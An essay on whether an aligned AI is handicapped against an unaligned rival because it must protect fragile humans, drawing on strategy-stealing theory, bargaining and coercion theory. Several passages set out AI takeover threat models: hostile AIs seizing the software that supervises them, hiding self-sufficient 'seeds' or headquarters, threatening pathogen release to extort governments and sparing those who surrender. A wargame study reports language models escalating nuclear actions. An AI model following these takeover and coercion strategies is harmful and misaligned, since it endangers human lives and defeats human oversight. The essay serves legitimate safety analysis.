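# Defending vulnerable humans as a burden on aligned AI in conflict with unaligned AI

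## The strategy-stealing argument and the problem of human fragility

An AI system that acts on behalf of people has to keep them alive. This duty might put it at a disadvantage in a conflict with an AI that acts for nobody, because the opponent could attack the people, or threaten to, and would have no population of its own to lose. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what humans want, have discussed this possibility since at least 2019. The discussion is still limited, and its central statement is four paragraphs in a longer essay.

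No conflict between aligned and unaligned AI has happened, so anything written about one is theory, analogy or scenario. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an AI called Agent-4, whose goals conflict with those of its makers, escapes from the company that built it. A competing company runs Elara-3, which looks increasingly trustworthy as testing continues. To achieve its goals, Agent-4 considers either taking over the world by killing or disempowering all humans, or making a deal with them for a share of future resources. How much humans would concede in such a deal depends partly on what Agent-4 could do to them if they refused. The scenario is a detailed guess and is not evidence that events would go this way.

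An AI's *principal* is the person or people whose wishes it acts on, here usually humanity or a large group of humans. An *aligned AI* tries to do what its principal wants. An *unaligned AI* pursues goals that no human gave it or would endorse; the usual toy example is a system that cares only about making paperclips. In a conflict between the two, the unaligned AI is the *rival*. *Influence* means resources and power of any sort, and it is *flexible* if its holder can decide later what to use it for. Flexibility matters more to humans than to a paperclip maker because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run.

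### The symmetry argument

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) starts from a world in which humans control 99% of the resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving human ends. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each has as many resources as the AI. If every group also acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred players are in the same position. Each should therefore expect a hundredth of the total, and the humans together should expect 99%.

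The argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which proves a version of it. In a unit-sum game, every player chooses an action, and the rules give each player a share. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1, and they may also depend on a fact about the world that the players do not know. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares, so that no player's position gives them an advantage. Taylor shows that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation if it knows the method the other players use to choose their actions. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

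The proof splits the large coalition into k − 1 groups, each as big as the opposing side. Each group picks its actions by the opposing side's method, and any leftover players do as they like. By symmetry, each group expects the same share as the opposing side. These k equal shares add up to at most 1, so the opposing side's expected share is at most 1/k. With k = 100, the large coalition has Christiano's 99%.

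The groups do not have to coordinate with each other for this to work. Taylor regarded that as a strength, since a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which makes it implausible to rely on the majority keeping better secrets. But the guaranteed share is at best proportional to the coalition's size, and it rises in steps. A commenter on the proof pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can get no more than half. Taylor also constructs symmetric games in which any majority takes nearly everything, so a minority has no general guarantee of a meaningful share. The theorem would therefore give humans no assurance if unaligned systems held most of the world's resources.

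Real conflicts fit the model only loosely. Taylor's own worry was that the right way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location, so it is unclear what copying another agent's method would mean. The model also assumes that total value is fixed, but Lukas Finnveden noted in the comments on Christiano's essay that in the real world someone can destroy value, or threaten to destroy it as a bargaining tool.

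### What the assumption claims

Christiano calls the step that applies the model's argument to the real world the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Where this holds, there is *competitive symmetry*, meaning each side's share of long-run influence matches its starting share of resources.

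The name "strategy-stealing" goes back to John Nash's proof that the first player can always win at Hex, a board game without draws. As Bodwin and Grossman recount in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019), if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move, which never hurts, and then use that strategy. The proof needs a symmetric board and fixed rules, which a contest over the future lacks. Even in Hex, it shows that a winning strategy exists, but not what it is.

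"Stealing" is a slightly misleading word for Christiano's idea. The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how an aligned AI could copy a long-term plan that it might be unable to observe or understand. Christiano replied that the AI would use whatever procedure its rival had used to find the plan, rather than watching and imitating the rival, and so arrive at a plan about as good. Dai also objected to the word "assumption", because people would have to work to make the claim true. Christiano had meant it as an assumption within an argument, for instance when judging whether a proposed way of building AI would lead to an acceptable outcome.

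Christiano's case for the claim is informal. Most plans for gaining influence involve gathering resources, and an aligned AI can follow the same plans but gather the resources for humans. Other plans work by passing influence to people with similar values. A group can copy these only if its values are at least as common as its rival's, so a minority cannot copy a majority. Some strategies cannot be copied at all, such as exploiting obscure parliamentary rules that happen to favor one set of values. Christiano concedes that he has no clean argument for the claim and treats it as a plausible default, to be given up if it fails in enough cases. The claim is attractive because it would make alignment easier. An aligned AI would only have to gather flexible influence as well as an unaligned one, and humans could decide later how to use it.

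### Human fragility

Christiano then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He puts alignment first and thinks it is the most important, because if people can build smart AIs but cannot choose their goals, the plan "build a really smart AI" serves only the paperclip maker. Several others involve advantages that some values have over others. For example, simple goals may be easier to coordinate around, and agents who do not care whether the world survives can take gambles that careful agents cannot.

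The fourth entry is *human fragility*, the ease with which an attacker could destroy humans or the conditions they need to live. An aligned AI may want to keep humans alive, both because they want to live and because they may have to survive in order to tell it what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips could gain ground on the humans by threatening to release an engineered plague, or by wrecking the ecosystems they rely on. The aligned side could build the same pathogen, but it would be useless against a paperclip maker. The next entry extends the point to manipulating people, which also corrupts an AI that takes its goals from what they say.

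Human fragility breaks both conditions that Taylor's proof depends on. The game is no longer symmetric, because releasing a pathogen can kill the aligned AI's human principals without harming the unaligned AI. The total payoff is no longer fixed either, since a plague destroys value without transferring it to another player.

In his seventh entry, on bargaining, Christiano imagines that 99% of agents hold value X and 1% hold value Y, and that the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless the two sides split it evenly. The X-agents cannot copy that strategy. The example does not mention biology and would apply to any sufficiently destructive weapon. Human fragility makes such a threat easier to mount, though, because a small force that could never destroy a planet might still be able to kill most of the people on it. Christiano had no strong view about how severe the bargaining problem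 is but "could imagine it being a big deal".

Christiano is more relaxed about fragility, though he hedges throughout. He writes that the asymmetry could arise but could also be reversed, because values implemented in machines depend on complex infrastructure, which may be a greater or smaller liability than humans' dependence on ecosystems. In the extreme, people could go into some form of storage and be revived later. He thinks this would work, but that most people would be very unhappy with a world that required it, and that it almost certainly won't come to that. He also expects, though not confidently, that people's short-term concerns are mostly compatible with defending themselves, and notes that a large majority can stop a minority instead of copying it. Overall, he concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to act on.

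Readers have been more doubtful of that verdict. On the Alignment Forum, where the essay is posted, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation, and their median estimate was 28%. This group is small and self-selected, and their doubts could concern any of the eleven entries.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the essay in a comment, using fragility as the only example of how strategy-stealing could fail. An unaligned AI could threaten to kill humans, who might be unable to respond in the same way because the AI might be less fragile than they are. In Shah's version, the problem depends on how easily each side can hurt the other. Shah nonetheless expected humans to keep at least 99% of resources if they had solved alignment, already held 99% and were not fighting among themselves. But Shah was puzzled about how the world would reach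 that position, since in the scenarios that seemed most worrying, people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AIs anyway, and those AIs end up with the majority of resources.

The idea still comes up, but it has not been developed much. In a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed ways good values might lose a competition even with capable, aligned AIs working for them, and listed the need to protect "frail biological humans" as a unique vulnerability. Carlsmith gave it one sentence, introduced with a "maybe", and was more worried about value systems whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

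Formal work on a related question has gone further. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if talks failed, so when one party can harm the other, the weaker one may accept a peaceful agreement that leaves it worse off than if the two had never met. In Mohseni's model, however, humans face the AI directly. With a capable aligned AI on their side, they might not be the weaker party.

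### The argument in four premises

Christiano and Carlsmith both leave the argument in outline. To spell it out takes three more definitions. A *threat* is a conditional promise to do harm unless the other side meets a demand. A *concession* is influence or resources that the threatened side gives up to avoid the harm. The *defensive burden* is everything the aligned side loses because a rival can harm its principal, which includes concessions, spending on protection, and whatever harm people actually suffer. The argument then runs:

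1. The aligned AI must keep its principal safe.
2. The rival has no matching liability.
3. The rival can turn this difference into influence in a way that the aligned side can neither copy nor neutralise.
4. The resulting defensive burden is large, and the aligned side cannot cheaply reduce it.

If all four are true, the aligned side ends with less than its proportional share of long-run influence, and competitive symmetry fails.

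An aligned AI's duty to protect people follows almost directly from the definition of alignment, although the definition does not settle how many people the AI must protect or how safe they must be. Whether an unaligned rival has a comparable vulnerability is an empirical question about what it needs to operate. If it cannot run without power stations and chip factories, its opponents can threaten those in return.

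The step from vulnerability to influence seems the most contestable part of the argument. Being easy to hurt does not by itself reduce anyone's influence. The rival gains from hurting people only if the damage weakens the aligned side or the aligned side gives up something to prevent it. If the aligned side could credibly ignore threats, or disarm the rival before it acted, the rival would gain little even if people remained as fragile as ever.

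The effect of a given burden depends heavily on how many resources each side starts with. In his eleventh entry, on the many things people value besides the long-term future, Christiano roughly estimates that if the AI spends everything on influencing that future and humans spend only a tenth, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. The same arithmetic applies to protecting people if final influence is proportional to what each side spends on gaining it. Humans who start with 99% of the resources and spend half of them on keeping people safe still finish with about 98% of the influence, while those who start with 50% finish with a third. Concessions need not follow this pattern, because their size depends on what the rival can threaten. In the example of the X-agents and Y-agents, a successful threat cuts the majority's share from 99% to 50%, however much the majority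 has left to spend.

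## What each side has to protect

The argument's first two premises are that an aligned AI must keep its principal safe and that its rival has no comparable burden. Both depend on what each side would lose if the other did as much damage as it could. The aligned side's losses depend on what the AI needs people for.

### The roles people play

In the July 2025 talk, Carlsmith separated three things that often go together: labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things those values are about. If parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Many workers today fill all three roles, because they work at their own direction and for their own welfare. Advanced AI could separate these roles. AI systems would earn the money and fight the wars, human values would direct them,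 and people would spend the proceeds on whatever they cared about. Carlsmith called this picture weird and thought it rested on questionable assumptions, but used it to ask whether human values could stay competitive after human workers no longer were.

Carlsmith expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive in the long run, so an aligned AI would eventually lose little strength if its people stopped working. It would still need them because it values them and takes its instructions from them. They need time and safety to work out what those instructions should be.

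Deaths matter most when the AI values the people themselves. Influence won later can't bring anyone back, and each further death adds to the loss. In the example of the guard, the children are the ones valued for themselves. The guard already knows what the parents wanted and could finish the night's work if they died, but would have no work left to do if the children died.

An AI that takes its orders from humanity needs people to instruct it, but it does not need all eight billion. If a plague killed half of them, the AI would have failed to protect half of humanity, but it could still consult about four billion people. The survivors might not want what the dead wanted, though, so an attacker who could choose who survived could influence the AI's instructions.

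In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano points out that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of human values only if the AI has access to the human. If nobody is left, the AI needs a full description of what that person wanted, and nobody knows how to write one. A paperclip-making AI doesn't have this problem, because its goal is equally simple whether or not any humans survive. Christiano considers this difference the fundamental long-term problem behind human fragility and calls it a big extra liability.

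His own account of how an aligned AI would compete makes the liability hard to avoid. The AI would gain influence first and ask its users later what to do with that influence, so there must still be users to ask when the competition ends.

How much people's deaths would damage the process of deciding depends on who does the deciding. Another commenter on Christiano's essay, Issa Rice, noted that "reflection" could mean that people actually think for longer, or that the AI predicts what they would conclude if they did. If people must do the thinking themselves, they have to stay alive for a long time and be able to think clearly. If the AI can predict the result, the process might continue after their deaths, just as recorded wishes might outlast them. Christiano thinks some idealised process of reflection is the best mechanism anyone can hope to find for capturing a person's actual preferences.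 Any particular version could fail, as he grants, and if everyone were dead, no one could object to the result.

Lukas Finnveden sorted Christiano's eleven failures into groups and put human fragility in two of them. One group covers advantages that some goals have over others, and fragility belongs there because only some values need humans to keep surviving in order to know what to spend resources on. The other covers things people want besides influence, which include staying alive. This division seems right because the two problems have different remedies. Better records and predictions could reduce the AI's need for instructions, but they wouldn't keep people alive. The first premise is therefore stronger when applied to people as things of value than as a source of instructions.

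### Two other handicaps

An aligned AI might have two other handicaps unrelated to human vulnerability. One is the extra work needed to align it, which researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith noted that people have often thought goodness is harder to measure than, say, clicks. An AI that pursues goodness may therefore take more work to build. This tax applies even if the AI never meets an opponent, and research could in principle eliminate it.

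The other handicap is moral limits on the AI's conduct. A paperclip maximiser might be willing to lie, cheat and steal, while an AI with good values might refuse. Carlsmith listed such limits separately from the need to protect frail humans. Moral limits reduce the AI's own options, whereas having vulnerable humans to protect gives its opponent another option, which is to threaten them. An AI could have either handicap without the other. For example, an AI that was devoted to its humans and otherwise ruthless would have no moral limits, but it could still be coerced by threats against those humans.

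In practice, an aligned AI's moral restraint would be hard to tell apart from its need to defend people. Suppose it declines to destroy a power grid that its rival is using. It might hold back because it thinks attacking civilian electricity is wrong, or because the people it protects would freeze, and only the second reason is part of the defensive burden.

### What a rival could lose

Under mutually assured destruction, nuclear powers have reason not to start a war because each can destroy the other. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the researcher Carl Shulman about how an AI takeover could happen. Shulman thought that mutual destruction might deter a rogue AI much less than it deters a country. He still did not expect AIs to fight for no reason. A lion that attacks a neighbour risks death to remove one of many competitors, and several AI factions that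 coordinated badly could also risk destruction for little gain.

One reason is that developers constantly create and destroy individual copies of an AI during training, so the resulting goals probably do not include much concern for the survival of any one copy. A group of AIs might then be satisfied with the outcome of a war as long as some copies survived with the means to rebuild. This is an inference about what training selects for, and Shulman cited no experiment that tests it. If it is right, an aligned AI should also care little about losing individual copies of itself, but it would still have to protect its people, because they have no copies.

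The other reason is that an AI could keep the means to rebuild. Shulman imagined a "seed", a remote, isolated facility with enough equipment to build the tools that build other tools, and so regrow an industrial economy. The seed would have to make parts faster than its existing parts wore out, but it would not have to match today's specialised factories. An AI with a few such seeds could start a nuclear war or release pathogens that killed everyone, lose nearly everything outside the seeds, and still achieve its goals eventually. Patel compared the seed to an ant queen, for whom the workers readily die.

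Shulman also gave the main limit on this argument, which is that with current technology the equipment for rebuilding would have to be very large, because chip factories depend on huge supply chains. For a compact seed, the AI would first have to develop something like a far more capable 3D printer.

Until then a rival has a lot to lose. It can easily hide its weights, the numbers that make up the model, because hard disks are cheap, but running the model is harder. Shulman gave the example of a model whose weights take up 80 terabytes, at a time when leading chips had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding the model would take 500 to 1,000 chips. The AI could probably squeeze many of its abilities into smaller models, and later design better chips, but at first it would depend on large server farms that an enemy could find. Shulman thought the AI would be most vulnerable in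 the earliest phases, and that a takeover would therefore probably begin in secret.

Holden Karnofsky identifies the same weak point in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines several hundred million AIs, each about as capable as a human working remotely, that conspire against humanity. If their plan became obvious, people could attack the few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore want a "headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. It might be underground or split between several sites. Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs would find a way to get one.

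A rival of this kind has to defend its headquarters, but this is probably a lighter burden than protecting people. The rival can put its headquarters where it is easiest to defend and keep the location secret. An aligned AI has to protect people where they already live, and their enemies know where that is.

### When machines can do without people

Early rivals also need human workers. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone for when this need ends. She calls an AI population *self-sufficient* if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its power stations and buildings with robots. To keep growing, it would eventually have to mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct new buildings to house them. Even an AI capable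 of all this might struggle to get robots in place before the electricity failed if humans were still doing the physical work at power stations when they died.

Cotra's milestone is relevant to the second premise because an AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. Until it is self-sufficient, an unaligned AI shares the aligned side's interest in keeping some people alive, so extermination is a poor threat.

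In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra debated when AI might become self-sufficient with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and has reported on robotics. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

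Most of Lee's doubts were about the physical world. Human hands have far better touch and control than robots' hands. Human bodies also heal and can work for decades, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week is of little use. Six years before the debate, Lee had seen simpler robots making deliveries on a university campus. They worked well and he thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still were not. He also doubted that the AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on workers who know how to handle one specific machine.

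Cotra replied that companies have a strong reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge, because a shortage of chips is holding them back. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She suspected that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, and she would not rule out a route that skips humanoid robots, such as small self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee's examples are evidence that machines spread slowly, but they come from a period when human engineers improved the machines. The two disagree mainly about how far those examples apply to a world with much more capable AI.

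The rival's need for workers may protect only a small share of people. Cotra and Lee also discussed an AI that directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra wondered whether thousands of people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee was unsure of the figure but guessed tens of millions, because someone has to be present in every mine, crawl space and forest where the robots cannot finish the job. Even 80 million people would be only about 1% of humanity. A rival that depended on human labour could still keep running after losing most of the population, as long as it had some control over who died. Its need for workers would not stop it from threatening a city.

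### Shared infrastructure

Christiano is right to reply that machines have complex infrastructure to lose, but an aligned AI has servers and power stations to protect just as its rival does, and it has people to protect as well. Dependence on infrastructure therefore reverses the asymmetry only if the aligned side could manage without it better than its rival could.

Human survivors could arguably rebuild an industrial economy after a war. People lived without electricity for nearly all of their history and have already built such an economy from scratch once, which makes them what Shulman calls a seed. If a war destroyed every chip on earth but left a fair number of people alive, the human side could start again, while an unaligned AI without a seed of its own could not.

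Winning this way would do dreadful harm. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers several ways the United States might fight an AI that had spread around the world. One is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a single explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts it tenfold. The pulse might damage the electricity grid more than the data centres.

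Attacking the grid would also harm the human side, because people need it too. Vermeer concludes that the attack would make sense only if it did more damage to the AI's ability to threaten humanity than to humanity's ability to respond. If the AI could carry on with shielded robots, or restore itself from backups, people would have crippled their own power, communications and computing with little effect on the AI. Vermeer assumes an extreme case, in which the AI is likely to be everywhere and can function without human maintainers. If the AI still relied on a few data centres, cutting their power would hurt far fewer people. The paper doesn't cover such local measures, or attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

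The second premise is therefore largely false of a new rival that depends on a few server farms and on human workers. It becomes more accurate as the rival spreads, automates its supplies and hides its equipment, and it would be close to true of a rival with a working seed. If the rival takes a long time to become self-sufficient, as Lee expects, the aligned side would have more time while its opponent also had something to lose.

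### Four test cases

Changing who or what each side cares about helps show where the asymmetry comes from. Suppose everyone the aligned AI serves dies in the first minute of a conflict, before it can respond. If its only goal was to do what living people told it, it now has no goal, and the rival has no real competitor. If it can work from records or predictions of what those people wanted, it can keep fighting for a fixed goal, without the liability of having people the rival could threaten. It could compete on equal terms and perhaps win its full share of resources.

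If the unaligned AI killed everyone, competitive symmetry would return, but the people it was supposed to benefit would be dead. The defensive burden therefore has to include harm suffered as well as influence lost. Killing everyone would also deprive the unaligned AI of a means of pressure, so if it wants concessions, it has to keep most of its hostages alive.

If the rival AI serves a human warlord, it is strictly speaking aligned, but with someone dangerous. Its principal can die, so both sides now have someone to protect. Shulman told Patel that an AI with deep access to computer systems might learn where individual leaders were and threaten their lives, giving each of them a powerful personal reason to go along with it. He was describing a rogue AI, but an aligned AI could use the same methods against the warlord if its moral limits allowed assassination.

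The warlord's AI would still have far fewer people to protect: one person, who can shelter in a bunker, instead of eight billion. But that person's death could deprive the AI of its instructions and most of what it valued, unless the warlord had named an heir. No single death could do that to humanity, so the warlord's side is more exposed to a total loss, while the aligned side is more exposed to partial ones. Deterrence should also work better against a warlord than against a rogue AI, because most warlords want to live.

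Patel remarked that human conquerors have a reason to spare a population, since much of a territory's value lies in its people, and that AIs might not have this reason. An AI that served a human ruler probably would, because human rulers usually want subjects. It might kill a great many people to get its way, but a threat to kill everyone would also endanger what its principal wanted.

A rival with no human principal could also have a liability if it valued something that already existed and that an enemy could destroy. People make good hostages because they already exist, nobody can replace them, and an enemy can reach them. Threatening a paperclip maker's existing clips would give an enemy little leverage, because it can always make more and those clips are a tiny part of what it hopes to make. But an AI might value something else that is as irreplaceable and exposed as people are, such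 as one particular forest or the reward recorded on one particular computer. The computer example has some plausibility, since Shulman begins his account of a takeover with AIs that want, among other things, to set their own reward to whatever they like.

If such an AI cared about the record on that specific machine, it would have to guard the machine much as an aligned AI guards people. Destroying one machine might be easier than killing humanity, which would reverse the asymmetry. But the aligned side would first have to find out what its rival valued, and the rival would have strong reason to hide it. The rival might also make backups, if a backup would satisfy it. Humans are more exposed because everyone already knows they want to live.

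Other possible rivals have almost nothing to protect. An AI with the "locust-like" values that worried Carlsmith would burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Wei Dai pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and might build AIs with that aim. Christiano agreed that those who want a barren universe have an advantage, similar to the one that comes from human fragility but perhaps worth listing separately. Against an AI that wants everyone dead, the asymmetry in what each side has to protect is complete. But such an AI would gain little from blackmail, because it wants the deaths that a bargain would prevent.

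The remaining case is an AI that pursues an abstract good and has no principal. To illustrate strategy-stealing, Carlsmith imagined a utilitarian that competes exactly as a paperclip maximiser would, but at the end, instead of paperclips, makes "utilitronium", a hypothetical form of matter that produces as much wellbeing as possible. Vulnerable humans would be almost no burden to such an AI. It would count the deaths of everyone now alive as a great loss, but one far smaller than the wellbeing it could create from the resources of whole galaxies, so it would give up very little of those resources to prevent them.

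So attachment to particular living people, rather than good values in themselves, makes an AI easy to threaten. Most people would want an AI to have this attachment. The utilitarian AI would also be inflexible, because someone would have to define the good in advance, and a mistake in the definition might be permanent.

An AI devoted to an abstract good would still be vulnerable to some threats. If it wants to prevent suffering, a rival could threaten to cause suffering, and the victims need not be human. Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might deliberately run programs that suffer, so that its opponents would be unwilling to copy its strategy. Christiano answered that it was not clear to him whether this was possible. If it is, a rival could use the same kind of blackmail against an AI devoted to an abstract good as against one devoted to people, and could carry out the threat without reaching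 any humans.

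## How a threat to people becomes influence over their AI

A rival that can hurt people still has to turn that power into something it can use, such as servers, territory or a promise to leave it alone. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking what you want from coercing someone into giving it to you. Taking it requires only more strength than the owner has, while coercion works through the power to hurt and depends on what the owner wants and fears.

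The power to hurt works best when its holder keeps it in reserve, unlike brute force, which succeeds by being used. Schelling's example is Genghis Khan, who early on killed the people he defeated so that they could never threaten him. Later he made captives, including women and children, march ahead of his army, where they would be the first to die if anyone resisted. A captive's family has this reason to give in only while the captive is alive. Caesar kept several hundred hostages from tribes he distrusted, so he could threaten them without sending an expedition.

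Schelling observed that opposing strengths can cancel each other out, but pain and grief do not. An aligned AI with 99 times its rival's resources should win a contest of strength. Its ability to hurt the rival might deter an attack, but would not make the deaths of its own people less bad. Schelling also noted that a driver who threatens a collision to get through an intersection relies on the other driver valuing life and limb, so the threat fails against an unmanned vehicle. An unaligned AI with a secure backup is like the unmanned vehicle, while an aligned AI is like a self-driving car full of passengers.

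For most of history, a weak force could not exploit this difference, because an army had to beat the opposing army before it could reach the people behind it. Germany's V-2 rockets could reach Britain in the Second World War, but they carried too small a payload to force a surrender. Nuclear weapons allowed a country to devastate an enemy without first defeating its army. A much smaller AI could coerce a larger one only if it had a weapon that could get past the larger side's defences.

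### What a threat needs

To coerce an aligned AI, a rival must be able to hurt people, and the AI must believe the rival would do so. The rival must also demand something the AI can deliver, and the AI must expect people to be safer if it complies. As Schelling pointed out, certain death gives the victim no choice, so a threat has to come with an assurance, spoken or not, that compliance will prevent the harm.

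Threats are hard to make credible because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, Daniel Ellsberg described a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes. If the victim resists, punishment comes too late to win the demand and may be irrational. Ellsberg listed four ways to make the threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it would forfeit by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

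The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* sets out when a bargain counts as extortion. The extorter most wants the victim to surrender and would rather not carry out the threat. Surrendering leaves the victim worse off than if nobody had made a threat, whereas in ordinary trade both sides gain. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists conditions that favour extortion, including that the threat would hurt the victim much more than the threatener. A rival AI that places no value on people easily meets this condition. It might still hesitate, because an attack could bring retaliation, kill workers it needed and use up its leverage.

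A threat to people can affect an aligned AI through the AI's own judgement or its principal's. During the early bombing of London in 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. The bombs terrified people, but to the government they were mainly a cause of inefficiency, and Schelling judged that fear of a few casualties was not going to coerce Churchill. Even an AI as steady as Churchill might give in, because a frightened principal could order it to.

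### The price of a concession

Suppose an AI considers one threat in isolation. Let *H* be the harm, measured by how much influence the AI would give up to prevent it. Let *p* be the chance that the rival does the harm if the AI refuses, *p′* the chance that it does so even if the AI complies, and *D* the cost of the demand. Refusing has an expected cost of *pH*, and complying costs *D* + *p′H*. The AI should therefore concede when

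*D* < (*p* − *p′*)*H*.

If *H* = 100, *p* = 0.3 and *p′* = 0.1, the expected loss from refusing is 30, and the expected loss from complying is 10 plus the value of what the AI gives up to meet the demand. The AI should comply if that value is at most 20.

How much the AI should concede depends on how much complying reduces the risk of harm. A rival that raised *p* to 0.5 by making its threat more credible could demand concessions worth up to 40. If the harm were equally likely whether or not the AI complied, the AI should concede nothing, however terrible the harm. But if *H* were 10,000, reducing the risk by just one percentage point would justify a concession worth 100. An AI that protects billions of people might therefore make large concessions to a rival it barely trusted.

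This calculation leaves out later demands. Suppose the rival demands 19. The AI's expected loss is 29 if it complies and 30 if it refuses, so it complies. But the people are still fragile and the rival still has its weapon, so the rival can threaten them again. Suppose that if no harm has occurred, the rival makes a second demand on the same terms, whereas refusing the first would have prevented further demands. Complying with both then has an expected loss of 29 plus 90% of another 29, or about 55, compared with 30 for refusing at the start.

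If the second demand would also follow a refusal, refusing the first demand now leads to a loss of about 50, and the AI should be willing to give up about 14 instead of 20. Repeated demands therefore do not by themselves make every concession a mistake. The reason to consider a policy of never conceding is that giving in may attract demands that refusing would have prevented.

If an AI judges each demand separately, a rival can exploit it by keeping every demand small. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the same 1966 book, Schelling calls this "salami tactics" and says a child invented them. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts bare feet in the water. If the parent allows that, the child stands up, and no more of the child's body is in the water than before. Similarly, an AI might let its rival keep one server farm and then find no good moment to object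 to the next.

### Bargaining like a nuclear power

In the 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman described how AIs could use coercion during a takeover. In his scenario, hostile AIs have taken over the software that people use to supervise them, but have not yet built robots that could defend their server farms. Shulman argued that if the AIs had a weapon that could kill most people, they would have the bargaining power of a nuclear superpower. A government that discovered the plot would have to decide whether destroying the servers was worth the lives of most of its citizens.

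Patel objected that governments might prefer even those losses to losing power permanently, since the AI's goal was obviously to take over. Shulman replied that governments would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true. The AI would ask only that people not interfere while it built infrastructure that could survive without them. Shulman did not think this threat would be enough for the AI to take over everything, but he expected it to deter many countermeasures people might otherwise take.

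The AI could also spare those who surrendered while everyone else visibly died. This would pressure each country and person separately, and it would give them some assurance that surrender would save them, because they could see that those who had surrendered were still alive. Shulman expected the AI to add rewards, such as advanced technology for countries that had fallen behind, and to warn each country that another might accept the deal first. He compared this with the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local allies made up most of the invading force. The Spanish later gradually subjugated those allies, so the precedent is also a reason to distrust such offers.

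In this scenario, people have no aligned AI because hostile AIs control every system. A capable aligned AI might find the weapon, prepare defences against it or expose a false promise, all of which would reduce how much had to be conceded. But it would also have more to give away. If it ran most of the world's industry, a rival could gain more by coercing it than by coercing a single government.

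The closest experimental evidence on how AI systems respond to such threats comes from war games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each player announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The players took 268 nuclear-level actions, ranging from signalling to attacks, and their opponents de-escalated in response to only 25% of them. The rate fell to 18% at the threshold for tactical nuclear use. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some reduced the level of violence.

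These results suggest that AI systems will not necessarily yield to a frightening threat. But they are weak evidence about how an AI would act when protecting real people, because the models were playing a role, and in some scenarios they were told they would lose their allies if they backed down. Behaviour also depended on whether a game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without one and lost them all, but it won 75% of games with one, sometimes by escalating suddenly. In 86% of the games, a simulated accident made at least one action more extreme than the player had chosen, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident. In a real crisis, accidents like these could kill people even after their AI had complied with a threat.

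### Promises the rival cannot prove

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, analyzes the problem with the bargaining model of war, in which two sides either divide a pot of resources or fight for it. Fighting destroys part of the pot, so some peaceful division is better for both. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each expects to get 40% of the original pot by fighting, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than that.

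Human fragility shifts the range of splits that both sides would accept. Suppose, in the same example, that war would also kill people, and the human side counts those deaths as a further loss of 0.2. It then expects only 0.2 from fighting and would accept any share above that. The rival could hold out for almost 0.8 instead of 0.6, even though it is no more likely to win.

This assumes the two sides can agree on their chances and trust each other to keep a deal, and Goldstein doubts both. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so they may disagree about who would win. If the AI's power is growing quickly, it may be able to demand better terms later, and the humans know this when they sign. The side that expects to weaken then has a reason to attack before the balance shifts.

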